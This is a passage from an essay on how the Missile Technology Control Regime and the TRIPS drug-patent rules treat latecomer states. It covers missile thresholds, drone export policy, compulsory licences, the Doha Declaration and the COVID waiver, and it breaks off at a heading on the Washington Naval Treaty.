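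Resentment probably matters more when the incumbents want something new, such as stricter inspections, because each state can refuse. The excluded states can no longer bargain with their votes on extending the treaty, so refusing new duties is one of the few ways they have left to demand something in return.

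## The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime consists of promises that exporters make to one another. A state outside it has no duties under the regime, so it can't protest by refusing new ones, as members of the nuclear treaty can. If the exporters won't sell it a missile, it can go without, build one, find another seller or try to join the regime.

### What the exporters promised

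In November 1982 President Reagan made it American policy to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Secret talks with other industrial powers followed, and on 16 April 1987 the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Each government promised to apply the same guidelines through its own export laws, but they signed no treaty.

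The threshold of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres goes back to a Pentagon meeting in June 1983. Tom Karako, in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), quotes a history of the negotiations by Richard Speier, an American official who took part. A specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear power was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The 300-kilometre figure was based on Korea, the most compact region where such missiles seemed likely to spread. The established nuclear powers could already make much lighter warheads, so the threshold reflects what a newcomer was likely to build.

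Complete systems above the threshold, and their main subsystems, belong to Category I. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever their purpose. This includes satellite launchers, because the same rocket could carry a warhead. A government may make rare exceptions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances, but it may never export a factory for making Category I systems. Category II covers smaller systems and a long list of parts, fuels, materials and test equipment, many of which have civilian uses. Governments review these exports case by case.

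Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and the regime has no secretariat or means of punishing a partner. Partners tell one another which sales they have refused and, by Karako's account, agree not to make those sales themselves. Admissions and changes to the control list need consensus, so any partner can block them.

The founders kept their own arsenals, and the United States went on supplying Britain with Trident missiles. The guidelines also exempt manned aircraft, which the founders exported in large numbers, even though a fighter-bomber can carry a nuclear bomb much farther than 300 kilometres.

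### One missile on both sides of the line

A rocket can carry a lighter load farther, so the same missile can fall on either side of the threshold depending on its load. The main dispute over this concerned China's M-11. CSIS gives it a launch weight of 3,800 kilograms, a payload of 500 to 800 kilograms and a range of 280 to 300 kilometres. China maintained that the missile's range put it outside the rules.

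Suppose the missile carries an 800-kilogram warhead 280 kilometres, and the rest of it is 2,140 kilograms of fuel and 860 kilograms of structure. In a simplified calculation, its speed when the fuel runs out is 2 kilometres a second multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its fuelled weight to its empty weight. Its range is the square of that speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity. The 2 kilometres a second is a round figure for the speed of the exhaust, reduced to allow for gravity and air resistance.

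| Warhead | Fuelled weight | Empty weight | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,800 kg | 1,660 kg | 1.66 km/s | 280 km |
| 500 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,360 kg | 1.89 km/s | 364 km |

The lighter warhead adds 84 kilometres and puts the missile in Category I, although nobody has altered the rocket.

Washington wanted to judge a missile by what it could do, regardless of how its maker advertised it. China accepted this principle, called inherent capability, in October 1994. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a missile meets this standard if it can generate enough energy to deliver a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres.

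The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires governments to consider the trade-off between range and payload. It defines a drone's range as the distance it can fly one way with full tanks. A surveillance drone that must return to base is therefore measured by the same one-way range as a missile, which later turned American drone makers against the regime.

### What the excluded states did

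China's concession on the M-11 was part of a side deal. The United States found in 1991 and again in 1993 that China was sending parts for the missile to Pakistan. After the second finding, it imposed two-year sanctions that denied the Chinese organisations involved new licences for listed goods. Washington lifted the sanctions in 1994, and China promised not to export any ground-to-ground missile above the threshold. As written, the promise was stricter than the partners' own rule, which allows exceptions, but it did not cover drones.

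China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the United States and other partners opposed its application. Washington cited China's weak export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* notes that China's missile-related sales broke its own pledges and American law but no treaty. In 2020 Christopher Ford, the State Department official then in charge of non-proliferation, still called Chinese suppliers the main source of missile equipment for programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan (Ford 2020, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*).

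India clashed with the regime over a satellite launcher. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on India's space agency and a Russian company, Glavkosmos, over a contract for rocket engines and the technology to make them. The engines burned liquid hydrogen, which is a poor fuel for a weapon because crews have to load it extremely cold shortly before launch. Under American pressure, Russia agreed in 1993 to deliver the engines without the technology. India did not successfully fly its own engine of this kind until January 2014. By then it had tested a missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, so the controls seem to have held back its satellite launches more than its weapons.

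India promised in 2005 to follow the regime's guidelines and applied to join in 2015. Italy blocked the application that October, during a dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing fishermen. India was admitted in June 2016 after a deal with Italy, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. As with its nuclear waiver, India did not have to give up any weapons. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) reports that Indian policymakers expected membership to improve India's access to missile technology. Membership also strengthened India's case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group and gave it a veto over China's application to the MTCR.

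Membership also seems to have helped India's missile programme. India's BrahMos cruise missile, a joint project with Russia, had a stated range of 290 kilometres, just under the limit. Within a year of India's admission, the two countries tested a version that flew about 450 kilometres.

South Korea accepted limits on the missiles it could build, which the regime itself doesn't impose. In 1979 it agreed with the United States, its main source of missile technology, to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. The range limit rose to 300 kilometres in either 1997 (Karako) or 2001 (Brockmann and colleagues), the year South Korea joined the regime. It rose again to 800 kilometres in 2012, and the two governments abolished the remaining limits in May 2021. North Korea's arsenal grew throughout this period, which made the limits harder for Washington to defend.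 As with its nuclear restraint, South Korea depended on American help and negotiated looser limits without breaking the existing ones.

Wilson and Swope (2025) argue in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that American strictness encouraged South Korea to rely on Russian suppliers for space technology.

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up more to join. Argentina had been developing the Condor II missile with Egypt and Iraq, using technology from several Western countries. President Carlos Menem cancelled it, and Argentina's entry into the regime became public in November 1993. *Ballistic, Cruise Missile, and Missile Defense Systems*, a chronology from the time, links the two decisions. South Africa ended its long-range rocket programme and joined in 1995. Brazil joined the same year, after dropping plans for longer-range missiles and adopting export controls, but it kept developing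 a satellite launcher.

All three had recently abandoned their nuclear weapons or ambitions, so they had less use for missiles that could carry a nuclear bomb. It is hard to tell how much the export controls contributed. Karako credits the presumption of denial with stopping or reversing missile programmes "from Iraq to South Africa to Brazil", but Iraq lost its programme mainly because it lost a war and inspectors then destroyed its missiles.

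North Korea, Iran and Pakistan built their missiles outside the regime with help from other outsiders. North Korea copied Soviet Scuds obtained from Egypt, then sold missiles and designs to Iran and Pakistan. Pakistan's Ghaznavi missile probably derives from the M-11. Brockmann and colleagues count thirteen states that exported new missiles with ranges above 280 kilometres between 1987 and 2021. Eight are partners in the regime, and the other five are China, Iran, Israel, Libya and North Korea. With that many sellers outside, the partners never controlled the whole supply. They could delay a programme that relied on Western parts, but a government willing to deal with North Korea could get round them. Iran and North Korea have since become suppliers to Russia, which is a partner.

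### The charge that the regime is a cartel

In 1997 Pakistan called the regime "a cartel formed by some industrialized countries" to promote their own security. Critics complained that controls on rockets held back satellite industries in poorer countries, and that the regime preserved the military lead of states that already had advanced missiles. The regime is more open to such criticism than the Nuclear Suppliers Group because no treaty bans missiles, so the partners can't claim to be enforcing a promise the buyers have made.

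Defenders answer that the guidelines and control list are public, and that any state may adopt them without the partners' permission. The partners also state in the guidelines that they don't mean to impede space programmes that could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council strengthened the defenders' case in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of missile technology. Many governments outside the regime have since copied its list into their laws.

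Formal adherence to the guidelines answers the complaint about secrecy better than the one about privilege. An adherent state receives briefings and can propose changes, but it has no vote and takes on the partners' duties, including whatever they later add to the list. The partners set up a procedure for formal adherence in 2014, and by 2022 only Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan had used it. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that other governments may see adherence as second-class membership and fear that adherents will never become partners.

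Good conduct does not guarantee admission to the regime. Turkey has blocked Cyprus for years. Russia has refused every applicant from the European Union or NATO since Bulgaria joined in 2004, and at least nine EU members have applied.

The complaint about space programmes has some support within the United States. Sean Wilson, a former White House director of space policy, and Clayton Swope write that Washington long declined to encourage space launch programmes begun after 1987, even in partner countries. The guidelines contain no such cutoff date, so American officials had in effect added grandfathering to the regime, and they applied it to both friendly and suspect latecomers.

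Complaints about the regime faded in the 2000s, when India and China moved towards it, but China has revived them. In December 2021 it narrowly won a UN General Assembly resolution that expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. Australia replied that the resolution undermined the export control regimes. China denies that it questions their legitimacy, and has told the UN that they play an important role. It objects to closed membership, overly broad lists and the way the United States uses export controls. Russia, a partner since 1995, has also found the format too narrow. According to The New Nation, its officials told the other partners in 2021 that a missile dialogue confined to the regime would be "a conversation of the chosen few".

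### How the United States loosened the rules for drones

The partners set the threshold with missiles in mind, but by the 2010s many slow surveillance drones exceeded it. Exports of these drones therefore faced the presumption of denial, and American manufacturers were losing customers to foreign competitors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States had exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all partners. Press and expert reports also name China and the United Arab Emirates, which are not partners, as exporters of such drones.

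In March 2018 the United States proposed moving drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour into Category II. It argued for the change at two annual meetings and five meetings of technical experts but could not get consensus, mainly because Russia objected. It then changed its own practice three times.

| Date | What the United States changed | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Treated drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II | The presumption of denial for missiles and faster drones |
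| January 2025 | Allowed more flexible review of some missiles, drones and space launchers for selected countries with strong export controls | The presumption itself and the ban on exporting factories |
| September 2025 | Began reviewing drone sales as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft | The presumption for missiles |

Ford defended the 2020 change as an interpretation of the existing rule. He compared the presumption of denial to the presumption of innocence, which evidence can overcome, and pointed out that the guidelines leave every export to each government's "sole and sovereign judgement". He is right that the guidelines don't ban these sales outright, but a court weighs the evidence against each defendant, whereas the US government set the presumption aside for a whole class of aircraft before any buyer had applied. It had tried and failed to get the other partners to agree to much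 the same change.

His stronger argument is about other sellers. Suppose a government values keeping a drone from a buyer at 10 and loses 3 in business by refusing to sell. If nobody else will sell, refusing leaves the government 7 better off. If there is an 80% chance that the buyer will get a similar drone elsewhere, refusing is worth only 2 on average and still loses 3 in business. With these values, refusing stops being worthwhile once that chance passes 70%. But a government with drones to sell has an obvious motive to overestimate the chance, and each new seller makes it easier for the next government to justify selling.

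The Trump administration made the commercial aim plain in September 2025. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an American official who said the policy would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China". The policy could also allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. But Turkey is a partner in the regime, and its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I threshold, so the presumption of denial cannot explain why American companies had no equivalent to offer.

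Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that special treatment for drones could later justify relaxing the rule for missiles with conventional warheads, since armies were increasingly using those too. Karako now makes that case, arguing that precise guidance has made missiles ordinary weapons and that American allies need large numbers of them to deter Russia and China. He would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies and also let them build the missiles themselves. In *MTCR Reform* (2025), a CSIS discussion, he described a bill in Congress that would remove the presumption of denial.

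Under Karako's proposal, the regime would discriminate by alliance instead of by technology. An American ally could acquire long-range missiles no matter how late it started, while countries such as Pakistan would still be refused. The United States has already moved some way in this direction by agreeing to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 1,000 kilometres. China questioned whether the deal that included the missiles was consistent with American commitments under the regime, but no MTCR partner appears to have challenged it publicly.

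### Russia's war and the need for consensus

Russia chaired the regime from October 2021 to October 2022. In February 2022 it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another partner. On 2 and 3 March, a week after the invasion began, the Russian chair led an outreach visit to Belarus, from which Russian troops had entered Ukraine, and no other partner took part.

The partners have kept meeting, in Switzerland in 2022 and Brazil in 2023, and can still agree on technical changes. In March 2024 they agreed to revise the entry on maraging steel, a strong alloy used in rocket casings. Brockmann and colleagues expected no agreement on new members while the war continued, and suggested that the partners consider majority voting for some non-binding decisions.

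Wilson and Swope go further, proposing that the partners either make decisions without Russia or form a new group that excludes it. American officials have said they believe Russia intends to share advanced space technology with North Korea, which would defeat the purpose of the regime whether or not Russia kept its vote. A group without Russia could update its list more easily, but it would leave another major missile producer outside, without even a formal promise to refuse the buyers that the others turn away.

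## Drug patents under the TRIPS Agreement

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) prescribes what each member's domestic law must contain, whereas the partners in the missile regime promised only to control their own exports. Governments signed TRIPS in April 1994 as part of the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). The twenty-year minimum for drug patents is part of a general rule, in the text published by the WTO, that patents must be available "in all fields of technology".

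A patent allows its owner to stop anyone else from making, selling or importing the invention. Many countries that are now rich refused for decades to grant patents on medicines. In 1970 all 22 members of the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, had patent systems, but only the United States, Britain, France and Germany granted patents on new drugs. Switzerland, Japan and Italy introduced them later in the 1970s, when their drug companies were already well established. Spain and Portugal waited until the 1990s.

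In 1970 India stopped granting patents on medicines themselves and kept only short patents on the processes for making them, so an Indian company could sell a copy of a foreign drug if it found another way to make it. In the memoir *WTO TRIPS Agreement*, Watal (2025), one of India's negotiators, credits the industry's growth equally to this policy and to rules that made foreign companies manufacture in India from the basic ingredients. By the 1990s Indian companies supplied most of the home market. Switzerland therefore gave up very little by accepting the twenty-year rule in 1994, but India had to abandon a policy under which its drug industry had grown.

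### Why poorer states signed

More than 50 countries did not grant drug patents when the trade talks opened in 1986, according to South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025). Its author, Carlos Correa, led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators. Most developing countries thought they had agreed to discuss only counterfeit goods, and held that position for more than two years. In the meantime, American, European and Japanese industry associations drafted a text that, by Watal's account, came very close to the final agreement. Developing countries did not submit their own text until May 1990.

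Developing countries gave way on intellectual property partly because they wanted to sell more farm goods and textiles abroad. Correa was in Montreal in 1988 when rich countries told them to expect no concessions on either without an agreement on intellectual property. The textile concession was valuable because rich countries were limiting clothing imports through quotas, which they eventually agreed to remove by 2005.

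The United States also threatened countries with penalties under Section 301 of its trade law, which allows it to penalise practices it considers unfair. In October 1988 it put 100% tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil granted no drug patents. In 1989 it placed India on a list of countries with weak patent laws. Some governments hoped that a WTO procedure for settling disputes would replace such penalties. But the United States still publishes the list, and India has been on it every year since 1989.

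At the end of the Uruguay Round, each government had to accept the whole WTO package or none of it. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old trade agreement, GATT 1947, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed terms of access to both markets. This fits Gruber's argument that states join an unwelcome regime once the old alternative is gone.

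Correa thinks coercion explains the outcome better than negotiation between equals does. In Watal's less bleak account, India realised by 1990 that it would have to concede drug patents, and tried to save the compulsory licence, a government's permission to make a patented product without the owner's consent. India's alliance with other Commonwealth countries collapsed under American pressure. India then proposed a single set of conditions for compulsory licences and governments' own use of patents. The European Community, Canada and Japan supported this, which isolated the United States. The resulting clause, Article 31, does not limit the reasons for which a government can grant a licence, and excluded states relied on it in most of their later disputes.

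### Delays and exceptions

The agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, but its duties arrived in stages.

| Members | When they had to grant patents on medicines |
|---|---|
| Developed countries | 1996 |
| Developing countries that already granted drug patents | 2000 |
| Developing countries that did not | 2005 |
| Least-developed countries | 2006 at first, now 2033 |

WTO members have twice extended the deadline for the poorest countries to grant drug patents. Bangladesh used its exemption to build an industry that makes nearly all the medicines its people use. A country loses the exemption when it leaves the United Nations list of least-developed countries.

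Developing countries that delayed granting drug patents had to accept applications from 1995 and store them in what was known as the mailbox. A company that applied in India in 1996 had to wait until 2005 for an examination, and any patent would run until 2016. India's parliament at first failed to pass a law creating the mailbox. The United States challenged this failure in one of its early patent cases at the WTO, according to *The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, a legal handbook. India lost in 1997 and changed its law in 1999.

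A drug could never be patented in India if a company had first sought a patent on it anywhere before 1995. Drugs usually take about a decade to get from the first patent application to the pharmacy, so Indian companies could keep copying most new medicines until the mid-2000s. This grandfathering favoured the latecomers, and it covered the main HIV drugs of the time.

Under Article 31, a government issuing a compulsory licence must normally require the applicant to try to negotiate with the patent owner first. It can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. It must also ensure that the owner is paid adequately and allow an independent review. The licence must mainly supply the domestic market. This condition hurt countries without drug factories, which had nobody at home to license and could not count on a foreign licensee to export enough.

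### South Africa and Brazil

South Africa already granted drug patents, and it had counted itself as a developed country during the TRIPS negotiations. In 1997 it passed a law that let its health minister authorise imports of patented medicines from countries where the same company sold them more cheaply. The drug industry's association and 39 companies sued in February 1998. They argued that the law was so vague that the minister could override any patent, in breach of the constitution and TRIPS. The United States backed them with trade pressure until 1999, when AIDS activists began disrupting Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign.

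When the hearing opened in March 2001, more than four million South Africans had HIV. The companies' combination of three drugs had cost over $10,000 a year for each patient in 2000. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a version for $350 a year. The offer made the companies' position hard to defend in public. They withdrew the suit on 19 April and agreed to pay the government's legal costs. South Africa kept its law and promised to apply it in keeping with TRIPS.

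Winning the case did not bring treatment quickly. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and his government resisted supplying the drugs through public clinics until 2003.

Brazil had promised free HIV treatment to everyone who needed it, so its government bore the cost of any price increase. It could have waited until 2005 to grant drug patents but began in 1997, under American pressure. It also gave patents to some older drugs that TRIPS did not require it to protect, including efavirenz, an HIV drug made by the American company Merck. In 2001 Brazil threatened to have a state laboratory copy efavirenz and another drug, nelfinavir, which Roche sold in Brazil. Merck cut its price by about 60% and Roche by 40%. The United States had meanwhile brought a WTO case against a Brazilian rule that allowed compulsory licences when a company did not manufacture in Brazil, but it withdrew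 the case in June 2001.

In May 2007 Brazil carried out its threat and issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz. Merck had been charging $1.59 a pill, or about $580 a year for each patient, and had offered a 30% discount. Thailand was paying less than half of Merck's Brazilian price. Under the licence, Brazil paid Merck a royalty of 1.5% and imported Indian copies for about 45 cents a pill, or $164 a year. With some 75,000 patients on the drug, Brazil saved about $31 million a year compared with the old price and $18 million compared with Merck's offer. Indian companies could supply the drug because Merck had first sought its patent before 1995.

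| Treatment | Earlier price | Later price | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three HIV drugs, poorer countries, 2000–2001 | Over $10,000 a year | $350 a year | An Indian company offered copies |
| Efavirenz for HIV, Brazil, 2007 | $580 a year | $164 a year | Compulsory licence and Indian imports |
| Sorafenib for cancer, India, 2012 | About 280,000 rupees a month | 8,880 rupees a month | Compulsory licence to an Indian company |

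### The Doha Declaration

In 2001 African governments asked the WTO to confirm that TRIPS did not stand in the way of public health. Their timing helped, because the United States and the European Union needed every member's consent to launch a new round of trade talks at that November's ministerial conference in Doha. In October letters containing anthrax had also led the American government to threaten to buy copies of Cipro, a patented antibiotic, unless the German company Bayer lowered its price. Bayer lowered it, and it became awkward for Washington to tell countries with millions of dying patients not to make similar threats.

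The Doha Declaration of 14 November 2001 says that TRIPS "can and should be interpreted" to support members' right to protect public health. It confirms that each member can choose its grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as an emergency. It also began the series of deadline extensions for the poorest countries. Watal, who was by then in the WTO secretariat, describes the declaration as confirming flexibilities the agreement already contained.

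Even if the declaration only confirms existing rules, it can lower drug prices in countries that never issue a compulsory licence by strengthening their bargaining position. Suppose a company charges 100 for a drug that a government could have copied for 40. If the government expects a compulsory licence to bring 30 in trade penalties, copying would cost it 70 in total, so it will accept any offer below that. If the declaration reduces the expected penalties to 10, the government will hold out for an offer below 50.

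The penalties continued, however. Thailand issued licences for two HIV drugs and the heart drug clopidogrel in 2006 and 2007. The United States moved Thailand to a more serious level of its patent list, and the American company Abbott stopped registering new medicines there. Thailand still announced licences for four cancer drugs in 2008, according to *Trade and investment liberalization and Asia's noncommunicable disease epidemic*. It did not carry out the imatinib licence after the drug's maker, Novartis, intervened.

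TRIPS requires patents for inventions but does not define an invention. India also used this freedom, and its 2005 patent law excludes new forms of known drugs unless they work significantly better. India's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2013 when it refused Novartis a patent on a form of imatinib.

### The export system and its one use

At Doha, ministers asked for a quick solution for countries with no drug factories. Members agreed on one in August 2003 and decided in 2005 to write it into the treaty as Article 31bis. It lets a government issue a compulsory licence purely for export. The importing country first notifies the WTO of the drug and the quantity it needs. Unless it is one of the poorest countries, it must also show that it cannot make the drug itself. The exporting country then issues a licence for only that quantity. The manufacturer must mark or package the drug distinctively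 and post the details on a website before shipping it.

Canada passed a law to use the system in 2004. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted a three-in-one HIV pill from the Canadian company Apotex, and Canada issued the licence that September. The first shipment left a year later. The licence covered 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for one year at two tablets a day. Apotex complained about the procedure and never used it again.

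No other country has completed a shipment under the system. The amendment took effect in January 2017, but 25 members had not accepted it by late 2025. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) calls the system "practically unused" and mentions the argument that its requirements are too burdensome. Those requirements are only part of the explanation, because for most of the 2000s a country without drug factories could buy Indian copies of older drugs that had no Indian patent and needed no special export licence.

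### Prices, new drugs and technology

India's later experience shows how the burden of the agreement grew as new drugs replaced those older ones. Critics predicted in 2005 that patents would make India a net importer of medicines, according to *To patent or not to patent*. India remained a large exporter. The economists Mark Duggan, Craig Garthwaite and Aparajita Goyal found that a drug's price rose by only 3% to 6% on average after it received an Indian patent.

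Kyle, Sampat and Shadlen (2025), in *TRIPS, pharmaceutical patents, and generic competition in India*, suggest that earlier studies examined the agreement too early. They took drugs that the United States approved between 1995 and 2017, identified when each company first applied for the main patent, and measured competition in India five years after launch. Drugs whose first application came after the 1995 cutoff were much more likely to have a main patent in India and faced less competition from copies. The earlier studies had concentrated on older drugs, which often had only weaker patents or none.

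*Impacts of intellectual property provisions in trade treaties on access to medicine*, a 2019 review, lists a simulation in which Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia used sales of quinolone antibiotics in 1999 and 2000 to calculate the rule's cost in advance. They estimated that removing the Indian copies would cost India about $305 million a year, mostly through higher prices for patients, while foreign companies would gain only about $20 million. These estimates show why a poor country might resent the rule even if it accepted that inventors deserve a reward. But a simulation of one family of drugs cannot show what happened to prices generally.

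A wider review from 2022, *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*, found that new patent rules were associated with higher prices in nearly every study it included. But many of those studies covered Europe and North America, so the evidence is most limited for the poorest countries.

Drug companies have a serious case for the rule. Developing a new medicine can cost more than $2 billion, including failures and the cost of capital, while copying one costs very little. If every country copied, companies would have much less reason to develop new drugs. Countries that copy also benefit from research that patients elsewhere have paid for. Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman found, in data on 642 drugs in 76 countries, that companies launch drugs sooner where they can protect them.

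The companies also argued in 2001 that patents were not what kept HIV drugs from most Africans. Amir Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White checked 15 drugs in 53 African countries and found patents for only about a fifth of the drug-country combinations. This supports the companies' argument for many small countries, but South Africa, which had the most patients, had patents on nearly all of the drugs.

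The argument that patents encourage research is much stronger for rich countries' patents than for poor countries'. Suppose a heart drug earns 95 in rich countries, and patents in poorer countries raise its earnings there from 2 to 5. The company's total earnings grow by only about 3%. A malaria drug might earn 1 in rich countries, and patents might raise its earnings elsewhere from 2 to 8. That triples total earnings to 9, but if the drug costs 50 to develop, no company will develop it for profit.

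Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan found that drug companies did more research after rich countries strengthened their patents, but that patents in developing countries did not lead to more research on the diseases most common there. Patents also do not reliably create a domestic research industry. F. M. Scherer and Sandy Weisburst found that Italian companies did not increase their research spending after Italy introduced drug patents in 1978.

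Article 66.2 of TRIPS also requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to least-developed members, but it sets no amount and no test of success. Suerie Moon studied developed countries' reports for 1999 to 2007 and found that only 22% of the programmes listed involved technology transfer aimed at least-developed members. A coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least-developed countries is now asking only for a voluntary list of suitable incentives. At a meeting in November 2026, developed countries reported on programmes that ranged from patent workshops to fish farming, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

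Companies increasingly decide which countries can have cheap copies of their drugs. In October 2024 the American company Gilead licensed six manufacturers to supply lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, in 120 mostly poorer countries. It left out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although people there had taken part in the drug's trials. The governments of excluded countries could issue compulsory licences instead. A South Centre report of November 2025 examined the laws of 15 middle-income countries that companies often leave out, and found that these laws allow considerably more use of such licences than governments have made.

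### What bilateral deals took back

At the WTO, developing countries could bargain together. The United States and the European Union have since negotiated with many of them separately, asking for stricter patent rules in return for better access to American and European markets. Many of the American agreements require data exclusivity, which bars a regulator for at least five years from relying on the original company's trials to approve a copy of a drug. A rival must repeat the trials or wait, even if the drug has no patent. This can also make a compulsory licence useless, because the licensed copy still needs the regulator's approval. Developing countries, with help from New Zealand, had kept this requirement out of TRIPS.

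Jordan accepted data exclusivity when it joined the WTO and signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2000. The charity Oxfam later examined 103 medicines that companies had launched in Jordan since 2001 without patents there. It found that at least 79% had no competing copy, which it blamed on data exclusivity. Oxfam was campaigning against such rules, and some of the drugs may have had too few buyers in a small country to attract a rival, so its figure probably overstates the effect.

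Other agreements directly limit the grounds for issuing compulsory licences. Singapore and Australia accepted such limits in agreements with the United States, although the Doha Declaration had confirmed that each country could choose its own grounds. Singapore's agreement dates from 2003, less than two years after the declaration.

A government may reasonably accept such terms, since clothing exporters gain from lower tariffs immediately, while patients pay higher prices for lack of generic copies only years later. The terms depend heavily on who is demanding them. In 2007, Democrats in the US Congress got the United States to soften some of its patent demands on Peru, Colombia and Panama. When the United States abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement, the remaining eleven countries suspended several of the drug provisions the United States had sought. India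 has so far resisted data exclusivity, but Watal expects the demands to return in its bilateral trade talks.

### The COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents, copyrights, industrial designs and trade secrets on products needed to fight COVID-19. More than a hundred governments eventually supported the proposal. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed it. The United States backed a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines.

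Opponents of the waiver argued that factories, ingredients and expertise were scarcer than legal permission. AstraZeneca had licensed its vaccine to an Indian manufacturer, and Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, yet other companies could not quickly copy Moderna's vaccine. Supporters replied that this was why they wanted the waiver to cover trade secrets too. But the waiver would not have forced Moderna to teach anyone its methods, so it would probably have helped more with simpler products such as pills and tests.

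The existing export system offered no quick alternative. In 2021 Bolivia notified the WTO that it wanted 15 million doses of a vaccine that the Canadian company Biolyse hoped to copy, but the company never obtained a licence. By the end of that year, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

On 17 June 2022 ministers adopted a much smaller measure. Correa and Syam point out that it waives only Article 31(f), which requires a compulsory licence to serve mainly the domestic market. For five years, developing countries can export any share of the vaccines they make under such a licence. By the time the measure was adopted, the world had more vaccine than it could use, and the Indian manufacturer had stopped making AstraZeneca's vaccine for lack of orders.

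Ministers gave themselves six months to decide whether to extend the 2022 decision to tests and treatments. Members could not agree, even after more than a year of further talks. The South African lawyer Fatima Hassan called the failure a "slap in the face", according to Medical Brief's *WTO Trips talks failure 'a slap in the face'*. The WTO reports that in November 2026 some members still described the decision as late and narrow, and one blamed bureaucracy for its limited use. Others replied that strong patents had made rapid vaccine development possible. The decision expires in June 2027.

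### Complaints against lawful conduct

The WTO ministerial conference that ended in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 30 March 2026 left developing countries with less protection than before. WTO law recognises non-violation complaints, in which one member accuses another of spoiling a benefit it expected from an agreement, even though the accused member broke no rule. If a country grants a patent on a cancer drug and then caps the drug's price, the patent owner's government could complain that the cap destroys much of the patent's value, although TRIPS does not forbid price caps.

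TRIPS barred such complaints for its first five years, and ministers had extended the ban at every regular conference since 2001. They did not extend it in Yaoundé, and it lapsed along with a separate ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. The two issues had become linked. The United States wanted to make the customs ban permanent, and according to IISD, a Canadian research institute, some developing countries insisted that both bans run for the same length of time.

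The United States and Switzerland have long maintained that members can bring these complaints once the ban expires. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that they cannot, because Article 64 requires ministers to agree first on how the complaints would work. Most members, including the European Union, Japan and Canada, take the same view. Kanth reported that Bangladesh, Colombia and India repeated this argument with support from several other members when they met again on 24 April, and that the United States and Switzerland still opposed it. The WTO's General Council met in October but made no decisions on reform or other matters, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

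*The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) doubts that many cases will follow. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a country that loses can often prevent a final ruling by appealing. Article 31bis also rules out these complaints against the export system. But a health ministry considering a price cap must now consider the risk of a complaint, which it could previously ignore, and South Centre fears that this will discourage lawful measures.

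The need for consensus worked against developing countries this time. In 2001 rich countries needed every member's agreement to start new trade talks, so African governments could ask for something in return. In 2026 developing countries needed every member's agreement to keep a protection they already had, and two members refused.

A weaker WTO would not necessarily free newcomers from TRIPS. The legal scholar Frederick Abbott argues that TRIPS standards are now so embedded in national laws and other trade agreements that they should persist whatever happens to the WTO. Drug companies already use those laws. *Global spread of pharmaceutical patent protections* (Okada and Nagaoka, 2016) found that by the early 2000s companies were seeking and obtaining patents on new drug compounds in the major Asian countries nearly as often as in the OECD.

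## The Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which also bound the leaders

TRIPS required little of the countries that already had large drug companies, but two other agreements required the leading states to give something up. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States agreed to scrap dozens of their own battleships. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the main producers of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer agreed to cut back years before poorer countries had to. Within thirteen years of the naval treaty, Japan had given notice to end it, but no country has left the Montreal Protocol.

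### Five, five and three

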